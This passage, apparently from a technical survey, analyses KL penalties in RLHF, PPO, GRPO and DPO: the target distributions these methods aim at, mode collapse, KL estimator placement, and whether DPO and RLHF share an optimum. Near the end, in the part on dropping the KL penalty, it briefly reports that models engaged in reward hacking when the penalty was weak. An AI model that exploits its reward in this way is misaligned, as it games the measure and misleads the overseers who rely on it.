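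In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often while still learning the format. The results on open-ended chat are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted the distinct kinds of answer it gave to a prompt. The base model averaged 4.01, ordinary training with RLOO averaged 3.88, and MARA averaged 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so ordinary training did not measurably reduce diversity on this measure, and only the forward version of MARA showed much of a gain. Neither version beat GRPO on a measure of semantic diversity.

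MARA improved the score from a second reward model not used in training, from 1.28 under RLOO to 1.45 and 1.60. A more even target may therefore have benefits besides variety, such as less dependence on the quirks of one reward model, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause of the improvement.

### Full support and practical collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) argues that regularising with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy then has full support, meaning that it gives every possible response some probability. The paper applies both terms to two models, one trained to insert errors into mathematical solutions and the other to detect them.

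For the tilted distribution, the premise is easy to prove. If rewards are finite, exp(r/β) is always positive, so π* gives positive probability to everything that π_ref does. We can also calculate how much. Since Z is at most exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward,

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y)·exp(−(r_max − r(y))/β).

The size of this guarantee depends on β. With rewards between −1 and 1, the range Juneja and colleagues use, a KL penalty alone guarantees each response at least 13.5% of its reference probability at β = 1, but only about two billionths of it at β = 0.1.

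The two positions are mathematically compatible. Full support rules out a probability of zero, but GX-Chen and colleagues are concerned with whether good responses are common enough to appear when someone uses the model, and full support alone doesn't ensure that. In the running example at β = 0.1, A has a positive probability but appears on average only once in 81 million samples.

Whether an uncommon response is likely to appear depends on the number of samples. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two approaches to a geometry problem, and people prefer one of them 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the less popular approach has a target probability of 1.7%. A user who asks once will almost certainly not see it, but a search that draws 128 samples has an 89% chance of including it at least once. At β = 0.01, even that search would almost certainly miss it.

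### Is the direction of the penalty to blame?

A rival explanation for the loss of diversity is the use of reverse KL divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that by focusing on this "mode-seeking" divergence, the field has overlooked alternatives that might preserve diversity. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute collapse in GRPO to reverse KL minimisation, which they say reinforces the first high-reward solution found.

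GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual intuition comes from fitting a restricted distribution, such as a single bell curve, to data with several peaks. In that case, minimizing the reverse divergence concentrates the distribution on one peak, while minimizing the forward divergence spreads it across all of them. If a model is flexible enough to match the target exactly, minimizing either divergence leads to the target, since both are zero only there. Collapse in a model that cannot represent its target is a separate problem.

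Changing the penalty's direction does change the target, however. At β = 0.1 in the running example, the target is (0.030, 0.030, 0.940) under a forward penalty, whereas a reverse penalty puts 99.99% on C. The forward target still concentrates on one response, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues, but it gives the alternatives much more probability. It barely distinguishes between them, though: A and B are equally likely to three decimal places, even though A has a lower reward.

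### Separate weights for entropy and the reference policy

The KL penalty is the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) minus the entropy H(π), and a single coefficient weights both terms. The cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π_ref(y) under π, discourages text that is unlikely under the reference policy, while the entropy term rewards variety.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each term its own weight:

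E[r] + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref).

The new objective has the form of a reward r + β·log π_ref plus an entropy bonus with weight α, so its target is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α = β gives the ordinary tilted distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same family by adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty, which makes α the sum of the two coefficients. When β = 0, the reference policy drops out, and only the reward would keep the text fluent.

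Slocum and colleagues motivate the split with a population in which 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% prefer the other, which gives a reward gap of log 4 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the ordinary target favors the majority response by 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 0.1, the upper end of the 0.01 to 0.1 range they report as typical, the odds are about a million to 1. Setting α = 1 would return the odds to 4 to 1, apart from any bias in the reference policy.

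Removing the KL penalty would not preserve diversity, because the target would then collapse completely onto the highest-reward responses. Attributing the loss of diversity to the penalty is therefore misleading if it suggests that removing the penalty would help. Increasing β would reduce the odds in favor of higher-reward responses, but it would also tie the model more closely to the reference policy. A better criticism is that developers can't adjust these two effects independently.

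In the running example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to 1 changes the target from almost all probability on C to probabilities of 0.103, 0.261 and 0.636 for the three responses. These are close to the 9%, 24% and 67% rates at which a Bradley-Terry rater would choose each response after seeing all three. The new target lies slightly below the reward-KL frontier, because only policies in the tilted family lie on it.

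The ratio α/β works as a temperature for whole responses, since the new target is the old one raised to the power β/α and rescaled. The temperature setting in ordinary text generation applies to each token separately, and it can change which response is most likely. Suppose a model begins with the word X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, and X has two equally likely endings while Y has only one. Each X response then has probability 35%, and the Y response has 30%. A very high token temperature pushes the Y response towards 50% and each X response towards 25%. A high temperature on whole responses brings all three closer to one third without changing their order.

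Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and with their own version of its loss, then compared the diversity and quality of 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with token temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. Against a wider set of sampling methods, it did best on six of the nine.

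On math problems, the new method helped only when the problem was hard and the model had many attempts. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10% with 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result with 128.

Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high α and that values between β and 1 worked better in practice than full proportionality. They suggest noisy labels as one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and when disagreement is only error, favouring the majority removes some of that error. The right amount of diversity depends on why people disagree, which the target formula does not take into account.

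### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to the expected reward itself. Many different responses can share an outcome, such as a final answer. Because expected reward is an average over the model's own samples, each outcome influences training in proportion to its current probability. If two outcomes are equally good and a third is worse, training with the exact gradient increases the lead of whichever good outcome was already more likely.

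Their theorem covers expected reward without a KL penalty, so it doesn't establish their claim that collapse is inevitable and that a penalty only opposes it. With a penalty, the training signal for each outcome also includes its KL penalty, and all the signals are zero at the tilted distribution. There, the odds between two equally good outcomes are the same as under the reference model, regardless of where training started. The theorem also doesn't imply that likelier outcomes gain probability when all rewards are equal, since no outcome then does better than average and exact training leaves the policy unchanged.

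Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. For an outcome with probability p_i and reward r_i, the model's raw score for that outcome, before conversion to a probability, then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i·Σr.

Training stops when p_i = r_i/Σr, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the running example the target is (0, 1/3, 2/3). Adding a KL penalty produces a compromise between this distribution and the reference policy.

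The new target is awkward for preference data because it depends on where zero is set, which comparisons between responses can't determine. Adding 5 to every reward, for example, changes the target to (0.278, 0.333, 0.389). Doubling the rewards leaves it unchanged, whereas the tilted distribution changes with rescaling but not with shifts. Inverse probability scaling is therefore better suited to tasks where zero has a clear meaning, such as a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With those rewards, the target is uniform over the correct answers.

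Sinha and colleagues tested the correction on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known, finite set of valid answers. They added it to GRPO, estimated each outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples, and kept a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The share of valid answers that the trained model produced rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in 3D reconstruction and from 10% to 61% in a task about Boolean programs.

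The causal inference result is the best of 15 combinations of group size and a cap on the scaling. The method is sensitive to these settings. Under the same cap, recovery was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64. The worst combination reached 17.6%, slightly above GRPO.

The drug-discovery results are harder to interpret. On one task, REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for generating molecules, found on average only one molecule with a reward above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while the corrected method found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues also used REINVENT as a baseline, on a task with the same name and reward threshold, it needed only about 1,430 evaluations to find 100 such molecules. The two set-ups must differ in some important way, and that difference may affect the size of the improvement.

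Estimating probabilities from a group works only if outcomes recur. In open-ended writing, all 16 responses in a group may be different. Each then has an estimated frequency of 1/16, so the correction multiplies every reward by the same number and can't favour the rarer responses. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with large and continuous outcome spaces, and *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) studies a density-based version for continuous outcomes.

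## Do PPO and GRPO, as implemented, aim at that distribution?

PPO aims at the tilted distribution π* when the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward in the standard way. GRPO usually doesn't, because it rescales the rewards separately for each prompt, which changes the effective β, and because the usual code for its penalty has the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). Some recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, which leaves the target partly undetermined.

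### Clipping slows training but doesn't move the target

PPO works in rounds. At the start of a round it freezes a copy of the current policy, π_old, and samples responses from it. Each response gets an advantage A, which measures how much better it did than expected. PPO then raises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where ρ = π(y)/π_old(y).

GRPO uses the same formula, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) works out its two cases. If A is positive, the term equals A·min(ρ, 1 + ε), so raising ρ above 1 + ε gains nothing in that round. If A is negative, the term equals A·max(ρ, 1 − ε), so lowering ρ below 1 − ε gains nothing. In the running example with ε = 0.2, the incentive to make C more likely in the first round disappears once its probability reaches 12%. If every round multiplied C's probability by exactly 1.2, C would need 13 rounds to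 get from 10% to above 90%.

Clipping doesn't affect where training ends. Each round starts with π = π_old, so ρ is 1 for every response and the gradient is the same as it would be without clipping. Another version of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty towards π_old. That penalty is at its minimum when π = π_old, so its gradient there is zero.

The penalty towards π_ref is different because π_ref stays fixed. Its gradient is zero only when the policy equals π_ref, so it keeps pulling the policy towards π_ref whenever the two differ. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between PPO with only a penalty towards π_old, which converges to the highest-reward response, and the RLHF objective with a penalty towards π_ref, whose optimum is π*.

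### Adding up the penalty over tokens

Since token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|x,y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x,y_<t)),

where y_<t is the text before token t. Charging β times the log-ratio at every token therefore gives, on average, exactly the penalty in J, provided that the charges are simply added up.

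This no longer holds when rewards are discounted. Suppose each token's reward and penalty are weighted γ = 0.99 times as much as the previous token's. A reward at the end of a 50-token response then counts for 61% of its value, and one at the end of a 200-token response for 14%. Adding the same positive constant to every response's reward therefore favours short responses, although preference data can't determine that constant.

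Averaging the penalty over a response's tokens also changes the target, because a response of length |y| then pays only β/|y| per nat. Repeating the derivation of π* with this price gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(|y|·(r(y) − λ)/β − 1),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Length amplifies the effect of a reward above or below λ. If A and B were one token long and C two, the target at β = 1 would be (0.130, 0.176, 0.694) instead of (0.279, 0.378, 0.343). By contrast, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, divide the whole objective by the number of tokens in the batch. With large batches this scales reward and penalty together and leaves the target alone.

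### Three ways to estimate the KL divergence

Implementations have to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators. With u = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a response y drawn from π, they are

k1 = −log u, k2 = ½(log u)², k3 = u − 1 − log u.

For the policy that picks A, B and C a third of the time each, the true divergence is 0.241 nats.

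| Estimator | A | B | C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | −0.588 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.241 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 0.006 | 0.725 | 0.301 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.005 | 0.504 | 0.241 |

k1 is correct on average but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative estimate of a quantity that is never negative, a problem that *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* also raises. k2 is never negative, but it is biased. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. Since u averages to 1 under π, this leaves the mean unchanged, and it usually cancels some of the noise.

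Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At a true divergence of 0.5, the gap was much smaller, with ratios of 2 for k1 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 was 25% too high. He concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2 as an estimator. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is good.

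### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Changing the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the penalty for each response and how often each response occurs. Putting the estimator in the loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the second. The true gradient is the sum of the two, so using the estimator in both places gives the correct gradient on average for both k1 and k3, provided the responses come from the current policy.

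For k1, the first effect averages to zero because the probabilities must always sum to one. Subtracting k1 from the reward therefore gives the whole gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise without penalizing the KL. Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, putting it in the loss gives the right gradient.

k3 in the loss has the average gradient −Σ π_ref(y)·∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, confirmed in simulations with 100 possible responses that training with this loss converges to the optimum for KL(π_ref‖π) and not to π*. (They call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse divergence, the opposite of the naming used here.) They consider this placement a bug and point out that the regularising effect is accidental, since it comes entirely from the u − 1 that Schulman added to reduce noise.

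Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse. By Shah and colleagues' formulas, the resulting penalty for a single choice has the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π). The second term grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero, and because it is subtracted from the penalty, it acts as a bonus, so the objective has no maximum. When a response becomes rarer than under π_ref, k1 gives it a bonus that raises its probability again, but k3 gives it a penalty that lowers its probability further.

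| Placement | Effective penalty | Target at β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | (0.279, 0.378, 0.343) |
| k1 in loss | none | (0, 0, 1) |
| k2 in loss | KL(π‖π_ref) | (0.279, 0.378, 0.343) |
| k3 in loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | (0.272, 0.248, 0.480) |
| k3 in reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | none |

The table treats each response as a single choice. Real implementations usually apply the loss token by token, and Tang and Munos show that this also drops the part of the gradient that comes from each token's effect on the penalties of later tokens. With k3, the gradient of the token-level loss isn't even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, because the earlier tokens come from π while the divergence at each step is averaged over π_ref.

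With k3 in the loss, the target depends on how the text is divided into tokens. In a two-token version of the example, the first token decides between A and "not A", and the second decides between B and C. At β = 1, the target for (A, B, C) is then (0.291, 0.355, 0.355), so B and C are equally likely, whereas C was almost twice as likely as B when the model chose among the three responses in one step. A token-level loss with k2 has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a target of (0.255, 0.391, 0.354). Subtracting k1 from the reward avoids it, provided that every token is credited with the penalties that follow it.

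### Does the wrong gradient matter in training?

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers and β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at some settings, and at the others the results were close to those with no penalty. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. Both results fit the table. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

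Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained this way scored on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the differences were 16% and 4%. In a shorter run at β = 0.1, all three placements with a correct gradient outperformed k3 in the loss.

Shah and colleagues sensibly recommend correct gradients as the default, but these comparisons don't show that the correct gradient caused the improvement. They hold β fixed while changing the divergence, and the same β can restrain a policy more under one divergence than another. Lower β gave better results throughout, and the run with no penalty did best in a separate test on code reasoning. Some of k1's advantage may therefore come from restraining the policy less.

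Tang and Munos compared rewards at a given KL, which removes this problem. They trained an 8B Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001 and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. They attribute this to the policy staying close to π_ref, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They also trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the KL divergence between them, so the policy started far from its target. k3 in the loss made little progress in this experiment, while the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

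### GRPO's stationary policy

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

GRPO then applies clipping and a penalty towards π_ref, usually the k3 estimator in the loss. Because the advantages depend on the current policy, GRPO doesn't maximise one fixed objective. The closest thing to a target is a stationary policy, which another round of training would leave unchanged. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives this policy. It ignores clipping, arguing that small steps never reach the clipping limits.

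In a large group, the advantage of y is A(y) = (r(y) − E[r])/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. At a stationary policy, A(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) must be the same for every response. Multiplying by π(y) and summing shows that this constant is β, because advantages average to zero. Therefore

π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − A(y)/β).

The tilt is 1/(1 − x), where x = A/β, instead of an exponential. The two are almost the same when x is small, but 1/(1 − x) becomes infinite at x = 1. No response with positive probability can have an advantage of β or more, so when β is small, the policy's average reward must be very close to the best available.

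Dividing by σ also changes the effective KL coefficient from β to βσ, because A/β equals (r − E[r])/(βσ). This coefficient varies by prompt and changes as the policy learns. In the running example at β = 1, σ settles at 0.82 and the stationary policy is (0.230, 0.215, 0.555). Using the exact KL(π‖π_ref) instead of k3 would give (0.192, 0.360, 0.448), the tilted distribution for β = 0.76.

The division also removes the scale of the rewards. If the rewards for A, B and C were 0, 0.1 and 0.2, GRPO would have the same stationary policy as before, but PPO's target at β = 1 would be (0.569, 0.315, 0.116), hardly different from the reference policy. Removing the scale protects GRPO from a badly scaled reward model, but on prompts where all the responses are about equally good, it magnifies differences that may be only noise.

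### A case with right and wrong answers

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the current success rate is p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a correct answer has advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has advantage −√(p/(1 − p)). Mroueh notes that GRPO therefore strongly reinforces successes when they are rare and strongly penalizes failures when successes are common. The gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99.

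With k3 in the loss, the stationary condition for the correct answer simplifies to

p − p_ref = √(p(1 − p))/β.

At β = 1 and p_ref = 0.2 the solution is p = 0.67. Mroueh analyses GRPO with the exact KL(π‖π_ref) instead and finds that each round of exact optimisation updates the success rate by

log-odds of new p = log-odds of p_ref + 1/(β·√(p(1 − p))).

Starting from 20%, the policy moves to 75% after the first round and 72% after the second, and eventually settles at 68%. A policy that started above about 93.5% would go to 100% instead, because the shrinking σ weakens the penalty faster than the policy moves away from π_ref. Vojnovic and Yun also find that the stationary policy need not be unique under this penalty.

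| Target success rate from 20% | β = 1, raw reward | β = 1, divided by σ | β = 0.1, raw reward | β = 0.1, divided by σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 40.5% | 68.1% | 99.98% | nearly 100% |
| KL(π_ref‖π), from k3 in the loss | 44.7% | 67.0% | 92.2% | 99.4% |

At β = 1, dividing by σ affects the target more than the direction of the penalty does, but at β = 0.1 both push the target close to certainty. Group size also matters. In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, by any amount. The target with k3 then equals the target for raw rewards in the table's second row.

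Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above p_ref if the reference policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If it never succeeds, p stays at zero. He also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The theory correctly predicts an increase, but at this β the target is above 99% for any question the reference model has even a small chance of answering correctly. Some shortfall is expected because the test questions were not in the training data, but the trained policy's success rate probably depends more on limited training and generalisation than on the target.

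### Resetting the reference policy

Some training runs replace π_ref with the current policy from time to time. If each stage is optimised exactly with the same β and the same reward, the first produces a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). The second uses that policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n stages the policy is

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(n·r(y)/β),

which is the target for β/n with the original reference. In the running example, two stages at β = 1 give the target for β = 0.5, and ten give the target for β = 0.1.

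Resetting the reference model turns the reference penalty into something like PPO's penalty towards π_old, which slows the policy's movement without limiting how far it can go. Resets can also make a training log understate how far the policy has moved. At the end of the second stage, the KL from the latest reference is 0.24 nats, while the KL from the original model is 1.06 nats.

In practice, training stages stop before the optimum, so n resets usually move the policy less than the formula implies. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with a KL penalty and training without one. The algebra would suggest this result, since enough resets remove the penalty's limit on how far the policy can move.

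### Published coefficients, and recipes without a penalty

The PPO experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used β = 0.05 with a learned reward model. Vojnovic and Yun report that in early 2025 the default for GRPO in TRL, a widely used training library, was 0.04. In work on mathematics and reasoning, Mroueh used 0.1, Tang and Munos 0.001, and Shah and colleagues 0.005 in one set of runs.

These numbers can't be compared directly, because the effect of β in PPO depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, while GRPO measures rewards in units of each prompt's standard deviation. The effect of β also depends on the form of the tilt. With k3 and β = 0.04, the wrong answer in the 20% example has a probability of about 0.1%, whereas an exponential tilt of the raw reward would reduce it to about one in 18 billion.

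As β approaches zero, the target for correctness rewards approaches the reference policy conditioned on the response being correct. At the level of whole responses, this holds for both directions of the KL penalty. This limit isn't far from π_ref. If the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, its KL divergence from π_ref is log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. This may be another reason Tang and Munos found little difference between the two gradients at β = 0.001.

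Some developers now set β to zero. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system from 2025, for the argument that this lets the model explore further and saves the memory a reference model needs. They also report that the library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss term.

With no KL penalty and a correctness reward, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it uses one solution or many. Clipping and dividing by σ don't narrow this set. The starting point and the details of training determine which of these policies the model approaches. If each step solved exactly for the optimal policy under a KL(π‖π_old) penalty, training would lead to the original reference policy conditioned on correctness, because each step would in effect reset the reference to the current policy. Ordinary gradient steps need not end there.

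The penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to the target. Shah and colleagues found that training without a penalty was sometimes unstable when the responses came from policies several updates old, and that k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it.

Dropping the penalty is safer with a correctness check than with a learned reward model, which has more errors to exploit. But Mroueh notes that earlier work found reward hacking even with automatically checked constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

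## Does DPO have the same optimum as RLHF?

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are unlimited and connect all the responses, and the model is flexible enough. The tilted distribution π* then has both the lowest DPO loss and the highest J. Two papers argue otherwise. Both make useful observations about training, but neither shows that the optima differ.

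### Deriving the DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β·log Z(x) cancels. Dropping x again,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β·log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

This equation connects people's choices directly to the optimal policy, with no reward in between. Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy being trained and look for the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable. If y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost, the loss is

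L(π) = −E[log σ(β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))].

This is the loss for fitting a reward model in the first stage of RLHF, except that the policy's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), replaces the reward model's score. In the running example at β = 1, the implicit rewards of π* are −0.768, 0.232 and 1.232, which are the true rewards (0, 1 and 2) with log Z subtracted from each.

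Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this way of writing the reward can represent any preferences that a reward function can. Subtracting β·log Z(x) from any reward function gives one that implies the same preferences and is the implicit reward of some policy. They also extend the derivation to rankings of more than two responses.

### The loss on a single pair

With unlimited data, both possible labels for a pair turn up at their true frequencies. Let p be the true probability that y beats y′, and q the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to that outcome. The average loss on this pair is

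−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The label entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the policy, so training can lower the loss only by reducing KL(p‖q), the divergence between the true and modelled probabilities of the two outcomes. Su and colleagues derive the DPO loss in this form, up to a constant, in an appendix.

The population loss averages these terms over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears. Under π*, q equals p for every pair, so every KL term is zero and no policy can have a lower loss, whatever the weights are.

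Any other minimiser would also need q = p on every pair in the data, which fixes the odds between the two responses in each pair. If the data compare A with B and B with C, the odds of A against C follow by multiplication. Since the probabilities must sum to one, only π* satisfies these conditions, provided that a chain of comparisons links any response to any other. Yang and colleagues call this a connected comparison graph. Without it, the loss leaves some of the odds undetermined. The frequencies of the pairs also matter if the model can't represent π*, since it must then fit some pairs at the expense of others.

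### The running example at β = 1

If developers draw pairs from the reference policy and discard pairs of identical responses, 67% of the comparisons are between A and B, 22% between A and C, and 11% between B and C. For each of three policies, the table gives the implied probabilities and the average DPO loss.

| Policy | B beats A | C beats B | C beats A | DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
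| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| One third each | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.541 |
| π* | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.534 |

The last row matches the true win rates exactly. Its loss of 0.534 is the average label entropy, the lowest loss any policy could have with these labels. If all three pairs were equally common, the minimum would be 0.510, but π* would still be the minimiser. Removing every comparison between A and C wouldn't change the minimiser either, because both would still be compared with B.

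The reference policy's row is the same for any β. Its implicit rewards are all zero, so it predicts a tie for every pair even though it is six times as likely to produce A as C. DPO therefore learns how far to depart from the reference policy, and the reference probabilities remain part of the target.

### Matching β and the reference policy

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if they use the same reference policy and equivalent values of β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) makes the second requirement explicit. Suppose y beats y′ with probability σ((r(y) − r(y′))/s), where s measures how noisy the raters are. Then a KL coefficient of β in RLHF corresponds to a DPO coefficient of β/s.

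The usual derivation sets s to 1, which means that reward is measured in log-odds. The scores of a reward model fitted to the labels are already in this unit, but developers may rescale them before running PPO. In the running example, normalising the variance widens the reward gaps by a factor of 1.49, so PPO at β = 1 has the same target as DPO at β = 0.67.

The reference policy can differ because public preference datasets often come from a model that the developer doesn't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest training a substitute reference to imitate the preferred responses, so that it resembles the model that produced the data.

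Such a substitute already reflects some of the preferences. In the running example, suppose each pair consists of two independent draws from the original model, including pairs of identical responses. The preferred responses are then 47% A, 37% B and 16% C. With these proportions as the reference, DPO's target at β = 1 is (0.178, 0.378, 0.444), whereas PPO's target with the original model as the reference is (0.279, 0.378, 0.343). The developer would see DPO produce C more often and might attribute this to the algorithm, although the difference comes from the reference policy.

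### Does a fixed dataset shift the target?

Su and colleagues sort fine-tuning methods by whether they try to match the policy to a target distribution, the implicit reward to the true reward, or differences between rewards. DPO belongs to the last group, which needs the least information about the reward because it matches preference probabilities.

They prove that methods in all four groups can share a target, but they make an exception for DPO. They compare DPO with a loss they call PRA-P, which averages KL(p‖q) over pairs drawn from the policy being trained, whereas DPO uses pairs collected beforehand. In Theorem 4.5, they state that the PRA-P loss equals the DPO loss plus two terms, one for the different source of the pairs and one for the entropy of the labels. Since DPO omits both terms, they conclude that its target moves away from π*.

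The theorem shows that the losses differ, but both have their minimum at π*, where KL(p‖q) is zero for every pair. Similarly, x² and 3x² + 5 differ everywhere but both have their minimum at x = 0. In the running example, the PRA-P loss at π* is 0 and the DPO loss is 0.534. The two extra terms each have a nonzero slope at π*, but the slopes cancel, so leaving out both terms doesn't move the minimum. Leaving out only the entropy term could move it, because a policy could then reduce its loss by producing pairs whose labels are easier to predict.

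Su and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the DPO loss is zero at π*. They caution that π* might be only a local optimum, but their own calculation shows that it is a global one. They assume a softmax policy with a separate adjustable score for every prompt and response, so it can represent π*. In the second derivatives they compute, each pair contributes a curvature of β²·q·(1 − q) times a squared difference, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in the scores, and every point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

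If anything, drawing pairs from the current policy makes the minimum less well defined. When a policy nearly always gives the same answer, most pairs contain that answer twice, so p and q are both one half. A policy that answers A 99.9% of the time and splits the rest between B and C has a PRA-P loss of only 0.009 at β = 1, compared with 0.086 for the reference policy, which is much closer to π*. As the policy approaches always answering A, its PRA-P loss approaches zero. A policy can't lower its DPO loss this way because DPO's pairs are fixed. The same policy has a DPO loss of 4.57, compared with 0.69 for the reference policy.

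### Must the optimum rank the preferred response first?

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if π* gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the other response. In terms of the reference policy, the condition is

log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

Otherwise, they argue, RLHF accepts the wrong ranking as a compromise with the KL penalty, while DPO keeps pushing the preferred response upwards.

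The running example at β = 1 is a counterexample. C beats B in 73% of comparisons, but π* gives B a probability of 0.378 and C 0.343. The condition fails for this pair even though π* minimises the DPO loss.

The failure is easier to see at β = 2, where π* = (0.439, 0.362, 0.199). C beats A 88.1% of the time but is less than half as likely as A under π*. To show that another policy has a lower DPO loss than π*, Yang and colleagues start from π* and move probability from the losing response to the winning one. They calculate that the loss falls, but they count only the labels on which the preferred response wins.

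Suppose we raise C relative to A until the two are equally likely. The loss on labels where C wins falls from 0.127 to 0.027, as expected from the proof. But A wins the other 11.9% of comparisons, and on those the loss rises from 2.127 to 3.611. The average loss rises from 0.365 to 0.455, so minimising the DPO loss does not lead to this change.

The proof's argument would also apply to pairs that satisfy the condition, because a larger margin always reduces the loss if only wins count. That contradicts the other half of the theorem, that π* is optimal for DPO when the condition holds. In a later proof in the same appendix, the log-odds at DPO's optimum equal the reference log-odds plus (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β, the same as for RLHF. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the substitution used to derive the DPO loss is valid whichever response π* ranks first.

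If a dataset recorded only the usual winner of each pair and omitted the reversals, DPO would push the margin up without limit, whether or not their condition held. The missing labels would cause this, and they would distort a fitted reward model in the same way.

### When the worse response stays more likely

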